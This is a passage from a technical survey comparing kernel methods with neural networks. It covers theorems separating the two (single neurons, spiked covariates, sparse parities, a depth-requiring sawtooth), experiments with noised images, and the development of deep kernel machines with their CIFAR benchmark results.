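Experiments can show that a particular kernel predicts less well than a particular network, while theorems can cover every kernel of a given type, but only for targets simple enough to analyse.

### Learning a single neuron

One of the simplest targets in these proofs is a single neuron, f*(x) = σ(w·x), where σ is a known nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit. To learn it, a method has to find the unknown direction w in d-dimensional space.

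*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) states that a network with one hidden unit can do this from about d log d examples. The figure comes from *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016), which showed that the gradient of the training error is uniformly close to the gradient of the true error once there are more examples than weights, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent on the examples then behaves much as it would with unlimited data, so the result covers training as well as what the network can represent.

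Kernel ridge regression does much worse if the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that its value stays the same when both inputs rotate together. The Gaussian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth both have this property. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the regression's error with such a kernel stays above a positive constant as d grows, even if the number of examples grows as d², d³ or any other fixed power of d.

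The reason is the number of independent polynomials of each degree. Any function on the sphere is the sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. In 100 dimensions there are 100 independent linear functions. There are 5,050 products of two coordinates, but 5,049 independent quadratic functions, because the sum of the squares is constant on the sphere. The same count gives 171,600 for degree three and 4,416,225 for degree four. In d dimensions, the number for degree l grows like dˡ/l!.

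A rotation-invariant kernel gives equal weight to all polynomials of the same degree, because rotations turn them into one another. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, xᵢ), so the degree-four part of the prediction lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The training inputs determine that space and contain no information about w, so on average the space can capture at most n/4,416,225 of the target's degree-four part, which is 0.2 per cent for 10,000 examples. For degree three the limit is 6 per cent, and both limits hold for any bandwidth or penalty.

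*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), by Ghorbani and the same three co-authors, proves that with between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹ examples, kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree l, and that kernel ridge regression reaches this limit.

However, the part that the kernel misses may be small. When d is large, the linear and quadratic parts of a rectified linear unit account for about 97 per cent of its variance. In 100 dimensions, a kernel could learn these two parts from somewhat more than 5,000 examples. Reducing the remaining error from 3.3 to 1.4 per cent of the variance would require learning the degree-four part, which would take millions of examples. By comparison, d log d is about 460.

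Yehudai and Shamir proved in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) that a linear combination of features chosen without knowledge of the target can learn a single rectified linear unit only if the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in the input dimension d. This holds even when the features are the outputs of a deep network with random weights.

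### When the inputs have a few strong directions

Fixed kernels often came close to fully connected networks on images, even though these theorems seem to imply that they would do badly. Ghorbani and colleagues explained this mismatch with their spiked covariates model.

In this model, the label is a function of only d₀ of the d input directions, plus noise, and the learner does not know which ones. Each of these signal directions has variance r², and every other direction has variance 1. When r = 1, the inputs look the same in all directions, as in the single-neuron theorem. When r is large, the inputs vary most in the signal directions.

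For a rotation-invariant kernel, the number of examples depends on an effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

With between d_effˡ and d_effˡ⁺¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, kernel ridge regression learns the target's components up to degree l and nothing above.

The formula holds because multiplying a coordinate's variance by r² gives the kernel's linear feature for that coordinate r² times as much weight, and a degree-l feature r²ˡ times as much. The number of examples needed falls by the same factor, from dˡ to (d/r²)ˡ, but it cannot fall below about d₀ˡ, the number of degree-l polynomials in the signal directions alone.

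The table uses the dimensions from Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The last two columns give the number of examples to an order of magnitude, without constants.

| Variance of signal directions, r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 256 | 66,000 | 17 million |
| 16 | 64 | 4,100 | 260,000 |
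| 64 or more | 16 | 256 | 4,100 |

In the bottom row, the kernel does as well as it would if it were given the 16 directions that matter. Learning a representation would then help little, because the inputs already have a good one.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove less about networks. They show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate the target with a number of units that depends on d₀ and not on r, since its hidden weights can be zero in the other directions. The theorem does not establish that training finds those weights. The evidence that it does comes from simulations with a degree-four target, in which a trained network with 4,096 hidden units had a much lower error than its NTK. The kernel's error rose quickly as r fell. The network's error rose too, though more slowly, and the theory does not explain why.

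### Adding noise to pictures of clothes

Photographs resemble the case that favours kernels. Images differ mostly in their low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, and their class also depends mainly on these. Ghorbani and colleagues reasoned that kernels should lose accuracy if the images also varied strongly in directions irrelevant to the class.

They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 training images. They split each training and test image into frequencies, added the same kind of random noise to the high ones, and converted the result back into pixels. The unchanged low frequencies contain over 95 per cent of the variation in the clean images, so most of the useful information remained.

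One experiment compared a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, versions of it with fixed features, the matching infinite-width kernels, and linear and quadratic polynomials. On clean images, every method except the linear one had similar accuracy. As noise in the images increased, the fixed-feature methods lost accuracy rapidly. The network also lost some accuracy but stayed well ahead.

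They repeated the test on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cats, with 10,000 training images. The network beat its NTK by 0.6 percentage points on clean images and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image.

In a further experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the low frequencies in the images with random values of the same mean and covariance, so that a classifier had to rely on the weaker high frequencies. Again the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the networks. The result held for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network and its NTK on all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

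The experiments therefore agree with the theorems. They also explain why high kernel scores on clean images are weak evidence that learned features are useless, since clean images happen to be easy for kernels. Even a quadratic polynomial performed about as well as the network on clean Fashion-MNIST, so the theorems are also weak evidence that learned features matter for such images. Anyone who knows which frequencies contain the noise can easily remove it, and a kernel that learns to reweight its inputs, as recursive feature machines do, might identify those frequencies from the labels.

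### Sparse parities and a single gradient step

The label of a sparse parity is the product of k of the d input coordinates, each ±1. Every set of k coordinates gives a different labelling, and these labellings are orthogonal, so a kernel that treats the coordinates alike has the same difficulty as with polynomials on the sphere. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) report in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* that NTK regression needs on the order of dᵏ examples.

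They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on such targets. The table shows the mean squared error on new inputs. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| d | k | Training examples | NTK | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

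A better fixed kernel would not help much. Even a kernel built from only the 27,405 products of four coordinates out of 30 could capture at most about 36 per cent of the target with 10,000 examples, averaged over the possible choices of four coordinates. Sparse parity is therefore a strong case for learned features, and several groups, starting with Daniely and Malach in 2020, have proved that trained networks have an advantage on it.

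Bengio and colleagues' 2005 argument against local kernels used the parity of all d bits as its example. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, notes that researchers strongly believe ordinary networks trained by gradient methods cannot learn this parity efficiently either.

Proofs about training often analyze only one large gradient step. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradients for each unit's weights point in roughly the same direction, which is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The step therefore stretches the network's kernel along that direction, which estimates the linear part of the target. In terms of the spiked model, the step gives the kernel a strong direction that the inputs lack. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, credit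 Ba and colleagues with showing in 2022 that ridge regression on the resulting features can beat fixed kernels if the step is large enough.

### A separation for every input distribution

These results hold for a particular distribution of inputs, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Feldman and colleagues asked in 2026 whether a network could have an advantage when the learner has to succeed on every distribution, and Barzilai proved that it can.

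In Barzilai's problem, the input consists of m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a rule, a list of bits that must be 1 and bits that must be 0. The label is +1 if at least one block satisfies its rule, and −1 otherwise. The learner knows the blocks' positions but not their rules.

The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, and each unit receives the bits of one block. Training begins with one step that moves each hidden weight up by 1, down by 1 or not at all, according to the sign of its gradient. Random noise in the biases makes different units respond to different small groups of training examples. Suppose every example in one unit's group satisfies the rule for that unit's block. Any bit value that never occurs in the group could violate the rule. After the step, the unit's input for a new example is close to a constant minus the number of these possible violations in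 that example.

Few units end up with a suitable group, so the hidden layer has to be extremely wide. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the output weights, which is a convex problem. Barzilai proves that the whole procedure reaches any chosen error rate ε below a quarter, for every distribution of inputs, in a time of at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

Any list of fixed features whose linear combinations can represent all these rules needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some positive constant c. For large m this is more than any fixed power of the network's training time.

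Few separation theorems cover training this fully, but the setup helps the network. Its connections match the known blocks, and its hidden layer trains for one carefully designed step. The network may also misclassify a fraction ε of inputs, while the fixed features must represent every rule exactly. The theorem concerns the number of features, and a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many, so the result constrains kernels only indirectly.

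The advantage also appears only at enormous sizes. If we ignore the constants and ε, m^(2/3) log² m is smaller than m only when m exceeds about 24 million, which means more than 10²² input bits. The theorem establishes an advantage in principle, but it cannot explain what happened on ImageNet.

### A target that needs depth

The networks in these separation results all need only one hidden layer. The results therefore support the claim that learned features matter, but they do not show that learning them requires depth. Ganguli and Constantinescu analysed a target for which depth does matter.

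The construction starts with the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying the function to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so applying it L times gives a sawtooth with 2ᴸ⁻¹ peaks, or 2,048 when L is 12. A network of rectified linear units can compute this sawtooth exactly with twelve hidden layers of two units each, but with only one hidden layer it needs about one unit for each change of slope, or some 4,000 units.

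Ganguli and Constantinescu then place the sawtooth on a circle, where the NTK's features are waves. The weight of a wave with frequency k falls as 1/k², so the squared norm ‖f‖² that ridge regression penalises grows as k². Since the main frequency of the sawtooth is 2ᴸ⁻¹, its squared norm grows in proportion to 4ᴸ. They conclude that NTK regression needs on the order of 4ᴸ examples. Making the NTK itself deeper changes only the constant.

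By comparison, the best guarantee any method could give for functions computed by small deep networks of this kind requires between about L³ and L⁴ examples. For L = 12, 4ᴸ is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000. These figures omit constants, including a factor of 144 on L⁴ in the proof.

The figure of 4ᴸ also appears to be too high. The proof takes a bound for the worst function with a given norm and applies it to the sawtooth. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) shows that with many noise-free examples on a circle, the NTK's prediction is close to a chain of parabolas joining neighbouring examples. A few examples per tooth should then be enough, so the number required would grow more like 2ᴸ. That is still exponential in L, so the kernel would still do far worse than the best possible method.

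A bigger problem is that Ganguli and Constantinescu could not train any network to learn the sawtooth for L of about 5 or more. They tried different depths and widths, residual connections, smooth activation functions and several optimisers, but in every run the network ended up predicting roughly the average value. Depth lets a network represent the sawtooth compactly, but it does not make the sawtooth learnable by gradient descent. The theorem therefore compares the NTK with an ideal method rather than with a trained network.

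Better evidence for the value of depth may come from data with a hierarchy of parts. Ganguli and Constantinescu cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues from 2023 and 2024, in which deep networks need fewer examples than kernels on such data.

### Local kernels

The theorem on spiked covariates covers only kernels that treat all input directions alike, which excludes convolutional kernels. This gap matters because Shankar and colleagues' convolutional kernel reached 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 with whitened images. No direction in whitened images has more variance than another, so the kernel cannot have relied on a few high-variance directions.

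Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied what convolution contributes to a fixed kernel. Their target is a sum of random functions, each of which depends on a patch of t neighbouring coordinates. Their kernel is also a sum over patches, this time of s coordinates. If s is at least t, and the target is not too smooth for the kernel, the error falls with the number of examples n as

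n^(−α/s),

where α measures how smooth the target is. The total number of coordinates d does not appear in the exponent.

The formula comes from counting the waves a kernel can learn. With n examples, it learns roughly the n waves it weights most heavily. A patch of s coordinates has about kˢ waves with frequency up to k, so the kernel learns frequencies up to about n^(1/s). The part of the target above frequency k has size about k^(−α), and substituting n^(1/s) for k gives the formula.

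With α = 1 and patches of three coordinates, halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as many examples. If one patch covers all nine coordinates of an input, it takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many. On an image with 3,072 coordinates, a kernel with three-coordinate patches would still need 8 times as many, but a kernel without patches would need 2³⁰⁷² times as many.

Sharing the same function across all patches divides the number of examples needed by the number of patches, because the kernel no longer has to learn the function separately for each patch. The exponent does not change.

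Favero and colleagues derived the exponent using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, and it closely matched simulations. They also proved a similar result for a penalty that shrinks as the amount of data grows, under an extra assumption about the kernel's features. On CIFAR-10, local kernels with smaller patches gained more from additional data, consistent with the theory.

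The result shows how a fixed kernel can avoid the large numbers of polynomials that make rotation-invariant kernels fail, and it helps explain the high scores of convolutional kernels on photographs. But someone has to choose the patch size. If s is smaller than t, the error never falls to zero, and if s is larger, the kernel learns at the slower rate set by s because it cannot adjust its patch size to the target. The target also has only one level of parts, whereas objects in photographs have parts within parts.

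### When learned features make predictions worse

Learning features can also hurt performance. Petrini and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer on targets that vary smoothly and in the same way in every direction, so there are no special features to find. Wide networks that learn features tend to use few distinct hidden units, at most about as many as there are training examples. This suits a target that depends on a few directions, but a smooth target needs units pointing in all directions, and a few units produce a function with sharp bends.

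They calculated how fast the error falls with the number of examples n, using heuristic arguments that they checked in simulations. For very smooth targets with five-dimensional inputs, the squared error falls as n^(−2.5) for the NTK and n^(−1.75) for the network that learns features. Ten times as much data therefore divides the error by about 316 with the NTK and by 56 with the network. For rough targets the two rates are the same.

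Petrini and colleagues found the same ordering on images. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaging over random starts to remove noise, and the fixed NTK had lower test errors than the networks that learned features. To find out why, they distorted test images, moving each pixel by about one position on average, and compared the effect on the output with the effect of random noise of the same size. The feature-learning networks were consistently more sensitive to the distortions than the NTK, although such small distortions hardly ever change what an image shows.

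This disadvantage depends on how the networks are trained. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fully connected networks overtook their kernels when trained with altered images, weight decay and a large learning rate. Petrini and colleagues point out that most proofs of the benefits of feature learning concern fully connected networks, even though feature learning can make these networks worse on images. Training makes the output of modern image networks less sensitive to small distortions, but Petrini and colleagues consider the success of feature learning in these networks still insufficiently explained.

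Smooth targets also removed the network's advantage in Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiments. On simple cosine waves with 5,000 examples, the NTK's error was about 10⁻¹¹ and the network's was about 10⁻⁷. With only 50 examples of the slowest wave, however, the network had the lower error.

Bhandarkar and Hanin worked out exactly when a single gradient step helps, for a deep network with no nonlinear functions. In the limit of very wide layers, the step changes the Gram matrix at layer l from K to

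K + c_l K y yᵀ K,

where y is the list of labels and c_l is proportional to l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/6. The change is 30 times as strong in the fourth layer as in the first. One layer is enough to produce it, however, and a larger step has the same effect as more depth.

They then used the new matrix in kernel ridge regression. For a given penalty, the new predictions are the old kernel's multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks predictions towards zero, and the learned features undo part of that shrinkage. This reduces the systematic error but makes the predictions more sensitive to noise in the labels. With no penalty, there is no shrinkage to undo, and the two kernels give identical predictions.

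Which effect is stronger depends on the data. In the model, the inputs have one direction of extra variance, and the target is a linear function that partly lines up with that direction. Suppose the variance is 11 in that direction and 1 elsewhere, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the target is 0.6, and there are half as many examples as input coordinates. The formula then guarantees that the learned features help when the variance of the label noise is between about 0.02 and 0.275, even compared with a fixed kernel with the best possible penalty. Above 0.275, the learned features increase the error of a lightly penalised fit.

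If the inputs have no strong direction, or have one that is unrelated to the target, no combination of step size and penalty beats a well-tuned fixed kernel. Ba and colleagues found an advantage for inputs without a strong direction, but their network was nonlinear. The results probably differ because a linear kernel already has every feature a linear target needs, so one gradient step can only rescale its predictions.

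## Deep kernel machines, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Aitchison attributed the poor performance of infinitely wide Bayesian networks to kernels that cannot adapt to the labels. If that is right, an infinitely wide model that can learn its kernel should do much better, even with no neural network. Aitchison and several colleagues, mostly at Bristol, spent the next few years building such a model, the deep kernel machine. It passes a Gram matrix through a series of layers and fits the matrix at each layer to the labels. Deep kernel learning and convolutional kernel networks also adapt to the labels, but by training features. A deep kernel machine has no features to train, so its accuracy is evidence on whether learned representations are enough or neural networks have some other advantage.

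### Deep kernel processes

Deep kernel machines started from the deep Gaussian process, in which each layer's kernel compares the values of random functions drawn in the layer below. If layer l has N such functions, or features, their values at the n training inputs form an n × N matrix F_l, with Gram matrix G_l = F_lF_lᵀ/N. Each column of F_l is an independent Gaussian draw with covariance K(G_{l−1}), the kernel matrix computed from the layer below.

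For many common kernels, that computation needs only the Gram matrix and not the features. The Gaussian kernel depends on the squared distance between two examples, and the average squared difference between the features of examples i and j is

G_ii − 2G_ij + G_jj.

Aitchison, Yang and Ober (2021), in *Deep kernel processes*, used this to remove the features. A Gram matrix built from N independent Gaussian features follows a Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over matrices, so a layer can draw G_l directly. A deep kernel process repeatedly applies a kernel function to the Gram matrix and then draws a new random Gram matrix whose mean is the resulting matrix.

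The random draws make learning possible because the labels make some Gram matrices more probable than others. Random weights play the same role in a finite Bayesian network. With infinitely many features, the randomness disappears and the layers reduce to the fixed NNGP kernel.

Working with Gram matrices also simplifies inference, because infinitely many sets of features share each Gram matrix and standard approximations handle that ambiguity badly.

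The Wishart version was still awkward to fit, so Aitchison and colleagues switched to the related inverse Wishart distribution. They also let each layer learn how far its Gram matrix could stray from the average. With the arc-cosine kernel, this model gave better predictive probabilities than the matching NNGP on seven of nine regression datasets, tied on one and was very slightly worse on the other. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.5 per cent, against 47.4 for the NNGP and 46.8 for a deep Gaussian process. On MNIST it reached 97.7 per cent, and the other two reached 96.5. All three models were fully connected and used only 100 inducing points, which kept the scores low. The gains are small, but they come from comparing closely matched models.

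### Restoring the balance between prior and labels

Drawing random matrices at every layer complicates training. Making the layers infinitely wide would remove the randomness, but in the usual limit it also stops the model from learning representations. Yang and colleagues worked out why and changed the limit so that the model still learns them.

Given the data, the log-probability of a set of Gram matrices is

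log P(Y | G_L) + Σ_l log P(G_l | G_{l−1}) + constant,

where Y holds the labels and L is the number of hidden layers. Only log P(Y | G_L) involves the labels. The sum is the prior, and each of its terms grows in proportion to the width N, because each Gram matrix summarises N features. The label term does not grow, since there is only one set of labels however wide the layers are.

Suppose a training example has a kernel value of 1 under the fixed kernel, but a value of 2 would explain the labels better. In a wide layer with N features, changing the value from 1 to 2 lowers the log-prior by about ½(2 − 1 − log 2)N, or 0.153N, which is about 15 with 100 features and about 150 with 1,000. If the change raises the log-probability of the labels by 20, it raises the log-posterior with 100 features but not with 1,000. At infinite width, no finite improvement is enough to offset the drop in the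 log-prior, so every layer keeps G_l = K(G_{l−1}).

Yang and colleagues restored the balance by giving the model N copies of the labels. The model treats its outputs as independent once G_L is known, so N copies multiply the label term by N. In the example, the gain becomes 20N against a loss of 0.153N, and the width no longer matters. Dividing everything by N and letting N go to infinity leaves the deep kernel machine objective, which training maximises:

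log P(Y | G_L) − Σ_l ν_l KL( N(0, G_l) ‖ N(0, K(G_{l−1})) ).

Here N(0, C) is again a Gaussian with covariance C, and the constants ν_l set the relative widths of the layers.

The copies weaken the prior without adding information about the data. With unlimited copies, the model uses a single Gram matrix for each layer instead of averaging over the possible ones. Yang and colleagues note that deep Gaussian processes, which do average, are much better protected against overfitting.

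### What the two parts of the objective do

The label term, log P(Y | G_L), is high when a Gaussian process using the top layer's kernel assigns high probability to the training labels. For regression, it is the marginal likelihood that deep kernel learning maximises.

The KL terms (Kullback–Leibler divergences) measure how far each Gram matrix has moved from the one the fixed kernel would have produced. For n examples,

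KL = ½ [ Tr(K⁻¹G) − log|K⁻¹G| − n ],

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is zero when G = K and positive otherwise. A very large ν_l forces the layer back to the fixed kernel, and a small one lets it follow the labels. Researchers can therefore vary ν and change how much representation learning a model does while its architecture stays the same.

The determinant in the KL term also discourages the failure that Ober and colleagues found in deep kernel learning, where training made all the examples look alike. As two different examples become nearly identical under G₁, its determinant approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit. The strength of this protection depends on ν, which is very small in the most accurate image models.

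In general, training has to find the Gram matrices by gradient ascent. There is an exact solution when the kernel function leaves its input unchanged, K(G) = G, all the ν_l are equal and the labels have no noise. The label term is then, apart from a constant, one more KL penalty, this time between G_L and the Gram matrix of the labels, G_{L+1}. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the formula that Aitchison had found for finite linear networks whose layers are as wide as their outputs, in which every layer multiplies the Gram matrix by the same factor:

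G_l = G₀ (G₀⁻¹ G_{L+1})^(l/(L+1)).

With two training examples and two hidden layers, suppose the input Gram matrix is G₀ = diag(1, 8) and the label Gram matrix is G₃ = diag(8, 1), where diag lists the diagonal entries and the others are zero. Then G₀⁻¹G₃ = diag(8, 1/8), whose cube root is diag(2, 1/2), so G₁ = diag(2, 4) and G₂ = diag(4, 2). Each layer doubles the first entry and halves the second, whereas a fixed kernel would stay at diag(1, 8).

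The example also shows how much depth contributes. With ν = 1, the three steps from inputs to labels have a total penalty of 0.75. The lowest possible total is 1.18 with one hidden layer and 3.06 with none, where the whole change happens in a single step. More layers make the labels easier to fit, but most of the reduction in the penalty comes from the first hidden layer, and a smaller ν would also have made the change easier. The example therefore only weakly supports the claim that learned representations need to be deep.

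Yang and colleagues checked the theory against finite deep Gaussian processes, which they fitted to subsets of 50 examples by random sampling. In most cases the learned Gram matrices closely matched those of the deep kernel machine once the layers had at least 128 features. The theory applies less directly to Bayesian neural networks, because their hidden features do not stay Gaussian after conditioning on the labels, so the objective needs an approximation. A deep kernel machine is the limit of a deep Gaussian process and only resembles a neural network.

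### Regression with the kernel free or fixed

Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository. Their baseline was the same two-hidden-layer model with every Gram matrix fixed at G_l = K(G_{l−1}), so only a few hyperparameters could adapt to the labels. The table shows root mean square errors on test data.

| Dataset | Examples | Hyperparameters only | Learned Gram matrices | Reduction |
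|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | 4.41 | 4.35 | 1% |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 5.38 | 5.10 | 5% |
| Energy | 768 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 43% |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 10% |
| Naval | 11,934 | 0.00064 | 0.00046 | 28% |
| Power | 9,568 | 3.81 | 3.58 | 6% |
| Protein | 45,730 | 4.21 | 4.10 | 3% |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 6% |
| Yacht | 308 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 38% |

Learning the Gram matrices reduced the error on every dataset, and on all but Boston the difference was larger than its error bar. The two versions share their kernel function, depth and approximation, so this is one of the better tests of whether adapting the representation helps. The improvement was usually small, but it was large on three datasets. The table includes neither a neural network nor a plain Gaussian kernel with a length-scale for each input, so it cannot show that the learned version is a particularly good regression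 method.

A third version searched for the most probable features instead of the best Gram matrices. Its objective lacks the log|G_l| term of the KL penalty, and that term keeps examples from collapsing together. On the eight datasets where it finished running, it had higher errors than the deep kernel machine, and on four of them it was also worse than the fixed kernel, so being able to change the representation did not reliably reduce error by itself.

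### Inducing points

Optimizing the objective directly requires learning a full n × n Gram matrix at each layer, so it has the same problem with large datasets as other exact kernel methods. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using m inducing points. The model learns only the m × m Gram matrix of the inducing points at each layer and uses it to compute the values for real examples.

Let the subscript i stand for the inducing points and t for training or test examples, and let K be the kernel matrix that a layer computes from the one below. The layer replaces K_ii with a learned matrix G_ii. The other blocks follow from the standard formulas for Gaussian prediction:

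G_ti = K_ti K_ii⁻¹ G_ii

G_tt = K_tt + K_ti K_ii⁻¹ (G_ii − K_ii) K_ii⁻¹ K_it.

If G_ii equals K_ii, the layer passes on the fixed kernel unchanged. Otherwise, the similarity between two examples changes according to how closely each resembles the inducing points. Suppose there is one inducing point, with K_ii = 1, and the layer learns G_ii = 4. If two examples each have a kernel value of 0.8 with the inducing point, their similarity increases by 0.8 × (4 − 1) × 0.8 = 1.92. If each has a kernel value of 0.1, the increase is 0.03.

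With m inducing points and n training examples, the computation for each layer grows as m³ + m²n, so doubling the training set roughly doubles the time once n is large. The model can also train on small batches, and new examples pass through the layers by the same formulas. However, the final predictor uses only the m inducing points, while an exact kernel method uses all n training examples. This loss of detail matters a great deal in the image experiments.

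### Adding convolution

*Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) extended the method to images. It used a kernel version of convolution that, like Shankar and colleagues', compares positions within images. The full matrix for CIFAR-10 would need 51.2 million rows, one for each of the 1,024 positions in each of 50,000 images. Using whole images as inducing points hardly helps, since just ten of them would take up 10,240 rows. Milsom and colleagues instead used inducing points with no spatial layout. At each layer, a matrix of learned mixing weights combines the inducing points from the layer below into artificial patches, and the kernel compares these with the real patches in the images.

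The models used the layout of a 20-layer ResNet, including its skip connections, which let information bypass some of the layers. The largest model had 512, 1,024 and 2,048 inducing points per layer in its three blocks, and training it took about 77 hours on one graphics processor. It reached 92.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The best fixed kernel reached 91.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

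Their most direct test of representation learning varied only ν, using a smaller model with 128 to 512 inducing points per layer.

| Penalty strength ν | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (fixed kernel) | 72.2% | 53.7% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 89.5% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 65.9% |

The 36-point gain on CIFAR-10 from letting the kernel adapt is measured against a very weak fixed kernel, shown in the top row. That kernel classifies only 72.2 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, while an ordinary SVM reached 98.6 per cent in 1998. On CIFAR-10, exact convolutional kernels had reached 77 to 91 per cent without learning anything from the labels. Most of the fixed kernel's shortfall therefore probably comes from approximating it with a few hundred inducing points.

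This compression affects a learned kernel less, because training can make the examples vary mainly in the few directions that matter for the labels, and a few hundred points can describe that variation. Learning a representation therefore has the advantage of needing fewer points, but the table does not show how much accuracy a kernel method would gain if it could use all the training data exactly.

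Removing the penalty did not lower accuracy, but it worsened the predicted probabilities. More inducing points helped throughout. In a longer series of runs, the smallest model, with 16 to 64 inducing points per layer, reached 83.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was still rising at the largest size tested.

### Stochastic kernel regularisation

The 2023 model overfitted, as might be expected of a method that uses a single Gram matrix per layer. To counter this, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024) reintroduced some randomness in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*. At each training step, they replace the learned matrix G_ii with a random draw from a Wishart distribution whose mean is G_ii. At test time, they use G_ii itself. The method works much like dropout in a neural network and resembles the random draws in a deep kernel process.

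They also wanted to train for longer, so they moved from double-precision arithmetic to a faster, less precise format. This made training about five times as fast but often crashed it. As the Gram matrices adapted to the labels, their largest eigenvalues became enormous relative to their smallest, and rounding errors then ruined the matrix calculations. The random draws slowed this down. Milsom and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with an approximation that is accurate when G is close to K,

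½ ‖G⁻¹K − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It needs no determinant, and it kept the Gram matrices far better behaved in a small test problem.

The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method, with four runs for each version. Accuracies are averages over the runs that finished. Jitter is a small constant that the method adds to the diagonal of each random draw.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy | Failed runs |
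|---|---|---|
| Full method, 1,200 epochs | 94.52% | 0 of 4 |
| Exact KL penalty | 94.46% | 1 of 4 |
| No random draws | 93.71% | 2 of 4 |
| No random draws, jitter kept | 93.46% | 3 of 4 |
| No random draws, exact KL penalty | 93.25% | 3 of 4 |
| No KL penalty (ν = 0) | – | 4 of 4 |
| Full method, 200 epochs | 93.45% | 0 of 4 |

The random draws added about 0.8 points, and training for 1,200 epochs instead of 200 added about 1.1. But longer training made the model overconfident, and the average log-probability of the correct class was worse after 1,200 epochs (−0.36) than after 200 (−0.26). The KL penalty had hardly affected accuracy in 2023, but now the calculations could not finish without it.

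### Against a matched network

Milsom and colleagues trained a neural network with the same layout as the deep kernel machine for the same number of epochs. They gave its three blocks 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels so that the two models had about the same number of parameters. They trained the network with two common optimisers: Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay. Log-probabilities closer to zero are better.

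| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log-probability | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.69% | −0.65 | 72.05% | −2.06 |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | 94.52% | −0.36 | 75.31% | −1.47 |
| Network, Adam | 94.55% | −1.30 | 74.13% | −1.92 |
| Network, SGD | 95.36% | −0.21 | 79.42% | −0.89 |

When both were trained with Adam, the deep kernel machine matched the network on CIFAR-10 and beat it by about a point on CIFAR-100, where the network needed a version of Adam with weight decay to do acceptably. The deep kernel machine also gave better probabilities on both datasets.

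Using the same optimiser for both models puts the network at a disadvantage, because SGD is known to suit this kind of network better. The deep kernel machine trailed the SGD-trained network by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100, where the network made about 17 per cent fewer errors. Milsom and colleagues briefly tried SGD on the deep kernel machine and found it less stable. Some of the gap may therefore come from optimisation, since researchers have spent far longer learning how to train ResNets.

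An epoch took about 260 seconds for the deep kernel machine and 45 for the network. Over 1,200 epochs, that comes to roughly 87 hours for the kernel machine and 15 for the network. The network was also more accurate, so anyone who only wanted to classify small images would choose it.

### Does representation learning explain the gap?

In 2024, Milsom and colleagues reached 94.5 per cent accuracy with a deep kernel machine, compared with 91.2 per cent for the best fixed kernel. They concluded from this improvement that it was increasingly likely that "representation learning really is the key reason" infinitely wide networks do worse than finite ones. Learning the Gram matrices appears to have closed about four-fifths of the gap between the fixed kernel and the SGD-trained network.

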